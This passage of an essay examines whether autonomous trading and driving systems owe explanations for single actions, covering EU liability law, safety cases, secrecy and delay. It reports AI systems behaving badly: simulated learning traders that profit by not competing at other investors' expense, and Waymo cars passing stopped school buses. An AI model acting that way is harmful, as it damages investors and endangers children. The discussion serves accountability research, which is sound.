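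Someone refused credit has a clear right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system, but someone run over by a driverless car must usually go to court to get one. This difference is odd, though lawmakers may have had a good reason for it. A pedestrian cannot contest a collision the way an applicant can contest a refusal, and the bodies that approve vehicles already have engineers who can judge a technical account.

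### Getting the evidence through a lawsuit

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to go to court. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and allows injured people to claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

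Previously, an injured person often had to prove a defect from evidence that only the manufacturer held. Under Article 9, someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way. This matters for vehicle logs. Investigators of the Cruise crash could read the car's logs only with the company's software and the help of its staff.

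If the manufacturer fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. If nobody can explain why a neural network steered into a cyclist, the manufacturer may lose a case it would once have won.

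Suppose a robotaxi sold under the new rules hits a cyclist in Munich. The cyclist presents a witness who saw the car swerve for no visible reason. The court orders the company to hand over its log for the half-minute before the crash and explain what the entries mean. If the log shows that the software mistook a shadow for a barrier, the cyclist has a single-action explanation and probably a strong case. If the company refuses to comply, she may not need an explanation to win.

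The directive has two important limits. First, a manufacturer has to disclose only evidence it has, so the directive itself does not oblige a company to record labels or predicted paths. The presumptions make a poor log less beneficial to the manufacturer, but it can still benefit from one if a judge finds the claimant's other evidence too weak. Second, the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so neither the customers in *Quoine* nor investors who sold at the bottom of a flash crash could have used it.

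### Who is owed what, and when

The table lists the main entitlements. Only those under the GDPR and product liability law let a harmed person directly seek the reasons for a single automated act, and the GDPR entitlement rarely applies to trading or driving.

| Who | What they can get | When | Source of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff at an EU trading firm | A general understanding of how its algorithms work | At all times | Delegated Regulation 2017/589 |
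| EU market regulators | A description of trading strategies, limits and controls | Regularly or on request | The EU's markets directive |
| Indian exchanges and SEBI | Registration, and a research report if users cannot see the logic | Before use and after each change of logic | SEBI's 2025 framework |
| The other side of a disputed trade | Evidence of what the programmer knew and intended | At trial | Contract law, as in *Quoine* |
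| British incident inspectors | Records and other evidence, for learning and not for blame | After an incident | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| Authorities in countries that apply the UN rules | A record of whether the person or the system was driving | After an event | UN Regulation 157 |
| NHTSA | The process and data behind a manufacturer's certification | When it opens an audit | US vehicle safety law |
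| A person subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data | On request | GDPR and case C-203/22 |
| A person affected by a high-risk AI system | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not for trading or driving | On request, after the decision | AI Act, Article 86 |
| A person injured by a defective product | Relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds | In court, once the claim is plausible | Product Liability Directive |

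## Whether a record of good performance can replace explanation

The law seldom entitles anyone to the reason for a particular trade or steering decision, and perhaps that matters less than it seems. Most people would sooner ride in a car that nobody can explain but that rarely crashes than in one that crashes often and whose maker can explain every crash. Someone who thinks good performance is enough could argue as follows:

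1. Explaining an output serves to let a person accept or refuse it.
2. When a system acts on its own, nobody can accept or refuse its outputs.
3. So explanations of its actions have no purpose, and what matters is how well it performs.
4. Testing and experience can show how well it performs without any explanation.

By definition, nobody can refuse an action output. The argument's doubtful steps are its claims about what explanations are for and what testing can show.

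### What an explanation is for

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, defends something close to the opening premise. He argues that the main moral reason to demand explanations from AI is to keep people in control, because someone who knows the considerations behind a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. He grants that if a self-driving car swerved into a barrier and killed its passengers, an explanation would help prevent another such crash. He considers this only part of the reason for wanting explanations, since it doesn't help an applicant who doesn't know that an algorithm wrongly refused her a loan. But for systems that act, preventing the next crash is a large part of what people want from an explanation.

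Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked when society expects people to explain their decisions, and found three conditions:

- The decision affected someone other than the person who made it.
- Knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, for example to improve later decisions or to compensate someone.
- There is some reason to suspect a mistake.

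An investor may well owe a client an explanation for losing the client's money, though she owes nobody one for losing her own. If a self-driving car veers off an empty road, that alone is reason to suspect a mistake. None of the conditions for requiring an explanation is that someone could have refused the decision beforehand, so the opening premise is false. People can also still refuse to let the system keep operating, since a regulator who can't veto a braking command can order the fleet off the road afterward.

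The argument from performance is stronger for compensation, since a pedestrian can sometimes win damages under product liability law without learning why the car hit her. But paying her would not help an engineer work out what to repair.

### What a good record can hide

Robbins argues that a record of success cannot justify a particular act. In Robbins's example, the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, and when a nurse asks why, a colleague replies that it must have been right because the best surgeon did it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that statistics cannot establish blame or innocence in a single case. Similarly, Waymo's low crash rate does not explain why one of its cars passed a school bus.

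A record can also look perfect until a rare disaster happens. Suppose a trading strategy earns $1,000 on most days but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing $2 million. It loses about $1,000 a day on average, yet it has about a 78 per cent chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of getting through a year of 250 trading days without a loss. Knight's router had a fault for about seven years before it did any harm. Someone who understood the strategy or the router could have found the danger before it caused a loss.

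A record also depends on what people choose to measure. The learning traders that Dou and colleagues simulated earned excellent profits, but they did so at other investors' expense by not competing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think statistical evidence suits problems where people can specify the outcomes completely and can wait for some harm to occur so they can measure it. Trading profits are easy to specify but are not the only outcome that matters, and measuring the harm from self-driving vehicles this way would mean waiting for people to be injured.

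*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) makes the best recent case for relying on performance. Durán argues that people can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output even if they cannot see how it works. But he doesn't think a track record is enough to make an algorithm reliable. He describes a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals and scored about 95 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy. He says that nobody would be justified in concluding from a man's face that he is a criminal, however high the score.

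In Durán's view, an algorithm's reliability also depends on sound methods for building and maintaining it, expert knowledge of the subject, and scrutiny by other researchers. So even under this defence of reliability, a company would have to account for how it built and checked its system. Durán adds that looking inside the face classifier would not have helped much. He seems to dismiss the idea too quickly, because learning that the classifier relied on the curve of the mouth would give most people a reason to distrust it.

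### Keeping opaque systems away from some decisions

Robbins takes a stricter view than the argument from performance. He holds that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and its effects, not on who or what makes it. His daughter owes an explanation for hitting her brother, but not for suddenly starting to dance. On this view, machine learning may be used to classify moles as possibly cancerous, since the result is only a biopsy and doctors cannot fully explain such judgements either. He would leave decisions that do need an explanation to people or to programs with explicit rules.

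He also describes what he calls a catch-22. An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones, but anyone who already knows which are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

Taken literally, a requirement to explain every decision that could hurt someone would keep neural networks out of driving, even if they crashed less often than people, because almost any steering command could. Nobody can tell in advance which driving decisions will need an explanation. Braking at a traffic light, for example, needs one only if another car hits the vehicle from behind.

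The catch-22 is also weaker than it looks, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than writing down all the good ones. Engineers could not write explicit rules that reliably find pedestrians in camera images, but any engineer can see that a car should not discard a pedestrian's past positions each time it relabels her, as Uber's did in Tempe.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using models that people can understand from the start. She argues that an explanation added later by a second model cannot be entirely faithful, because a fully faithful one could replace the original. An explanation that matches the original model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the user may not know which.

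Rudin also denies that understandable models must be less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. Interpretable results led to larger gains because they helped the team find errors in its data and assumptions.

Her proposal fits trading better than driving. She says simple models often do as well as complex ones on structured data, such as prices and order sizes, though in trading a 1 per cent difference could be the entire profit. She acknowledges that neural networks are much better at interpreting images, and that interpretability is much harder to define there, although designers can still build in some forms of it. A car's system might, for example, include readable steps such as a list of objects and their predicted paths. An understandable system still needs testing, since Knight's code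 and the 9 per cent rule in the flash crash were both readable and did great damage.

Some recent work suggests that full explanation may be impossible. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) argues that no system in a complex environment can both perform well enough for practical use and have an explanation that is understandable to people and faithful to everything the system does. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) finds that explanation has limits even when the explainer knows everything, communicates perfectly and wants to help. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), earlier studies suggest that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance on tasks they do with an AI system's help.

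These are good reasons not to demand a complete account of a neural network, but they do not show that performance is enough. The Tempe investigators needed to explain only six seconds of the Uber system's behaviour. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* itself recommends explaining the behaviour that matters for a system's use. But a false explanation can do more harm than none, as *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) warns, so a company that cannot find the cause of a crash should say so.

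### A stricter standard for machines than for people

People often accept much vaguer explanations from each other than they demand from machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call this a double standard. They cite evidence that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A lender, for example, may decide largely on how much she likes an applicant in the first few seconds, yet nobody asks her to explain what happened in her brain. People also accept Mary's explanation that she stayed at home on Saturday to save money for a house.

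Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. They object to demands to see a system's inner workings, especially when these would prevent the use of a system that makes better decisions. They think a machine should give the kind of reasons people give.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human opacity is safer because people's hidden processes evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, while AI systems differ widely and change fast. Hill's main example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but self-driving cars also illustrate the point. A human driver who has stopped for a school bus is unlikely to decide she is blocking it and drive on past the children, as Waymo's cars sometimes did after a software update. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*,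 also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain kinds of situation.

Human-style reasons may also be too easy for a machine to produce. Alpamayo's one-sentence reasons are the kind Zerilli and colleagues recommend, yet the newer version planned almost the same path when researchers deleted them. People's stated reasons may be no better, but a car, unlike a person, can keep an exact log. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose holding AI, for now, to roughly the standard of explanation the law sets for people, and they note that a machine can store its inputs and intermediate steps without forgetting. Asking for a better record from whoever can supply one doesn't seem unfair. Even an equal standard would not let performance replace explanation, because someone who has driven safely for thirty years still has to answer questions after hitting a person.

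### Safety cases

Engineers use safety cases to combine evidence of good performance with an explanation of why they expect it to continue. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents one for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in a simulator and can take instructions from a user. Its main claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use under certain conditions, including that it drives in that simulator and relies on a camera. The researchers then listed five things the system must do and nine situations it might be in, such as overtaking or reversing, and worked out what could go wrong in each.

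One of the five is to reject dangerous instructions. They make this a separate claim and divide it into smaller claims about particular situations, for example that SimLingo will not obey an instruction to reverse when reversing is dangerous. They keep dividing until evidence such as a test result can support each claim directly.

A reader can learn from a safety case why the developer trusts the system, and under what conditions, without learning why the system took any particular action. But correcting the safety case may require explaining a single action. Suppose Waymo's safety case includes the claim that its cars wait for stopped school buses. The incident on 12 January 2026, when a car passed a stopped bus, would show that the claim was not always true. Only an account of that incident could show that the problem was an answer from remote staff and not the car's ability to detect the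 bus. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) regards some incidents as inevitable in open traffic, so even a good safety case will need corrections of this kind.

Waymo does not treat its crash record as sufficient either. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out twelve criteria that the company uses before it approves a major change. They call choosing between overall statistics and evidence about behaviour in single events a "false choice", and say that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one figure. One criterion compares predicted crash rates with those of human drivers. Another covers traffic rules and can use the success rate per encounter, the figure missing from the dispute over school buses. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company uses crash data collected after launch to check its predictions.

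The paper leaves out the numerical targets, however, so an outsider cannot judge how strict the criteria are. The company also writes its own safety case and has an incentive to look for evidence that supports it, so someone independent needs to look for evidence against it.

The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles require a safety case as well as good performance. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, notes that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

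### Secrets and manipulation

Explanations also have drawbacks. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists seven, including lost accuracy, the need to store logs, the exposure of trade secrets and the risk that outsiders will exploit what they learn. The last two matter most in trading, where rivals can copy a strategy or trade against it.

A rival could have exploited the selling algorithm in the flash crash by knowing only its 9 per cent rule. The rival could have illegally traded contracts back and forth with a partner to raise the volume, which would have made the algorithm sell faster, and then bought at the lower price.

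Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest using counterfactual explanations to keep a system's contents secret. These explanations protect a complicated model fairly well but a simple rule badly. Anyone who learned how many contracts the algorithm would sell after a quiet minute and after a busy one could guess the rule.

Giving a regulator confidential access solves most of this problem, because the regulator can ask as many questions as it likes without the market learning the answers. Beaudouin and colleagues accept that after a serious accident the authorities will need the source code and all other relevant material. A firm could also publish an explanation once it no longer uses the strategy. But with confidential access, everyone else must rely on the regulator's skill and independence, and an investor who lost money may still learn nothing.

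Secrecy also sometimes protects only a company's income. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether people will commit further crimes. It uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate than three simple rules about age and past offences, which nobody could sell for much. The case for secrecy is weaker for a crash than for a trading strategy. If Cruise's rivals learn why its car dragged a woman along the street, they can check their own cars for the same fault.

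### Delay

A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers two metres in a tenth of a second, about the time Alpamayo needs to get from camera images to a planned path. If the car had to wait three seconds for a person to read a reason, it would travel 60 metres. A trading algorithm that sends orders in less than a thousandth of a second could miss the trade if it waited even briefly.

This objection rules out requiring a person to read an explanation before each action, but it doesn't rule out explaining the action afterwards. A car can brake immediately and store the data that investigators will need, and they can then take months to explain what it did. Some models, such as AutoVLA, write out their reasoning before they plan a path, which delays the plan. AutoVLA's designers would have to justify that delay by showing that the written reasoning improves the car's driving.

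Explaining decisions later shifts the work to system design and data storage. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a person can usually give reasons when asked, whereas an AI system keeps only what its designers decided to keep. Beaudouin and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car's recorder could hold only the last three hours of driving. That is enough after a crash that stops the car, but if a school district finds a violation on its bus cameras the following week, the car will have recorded over the evidence unless the company saved a copy.
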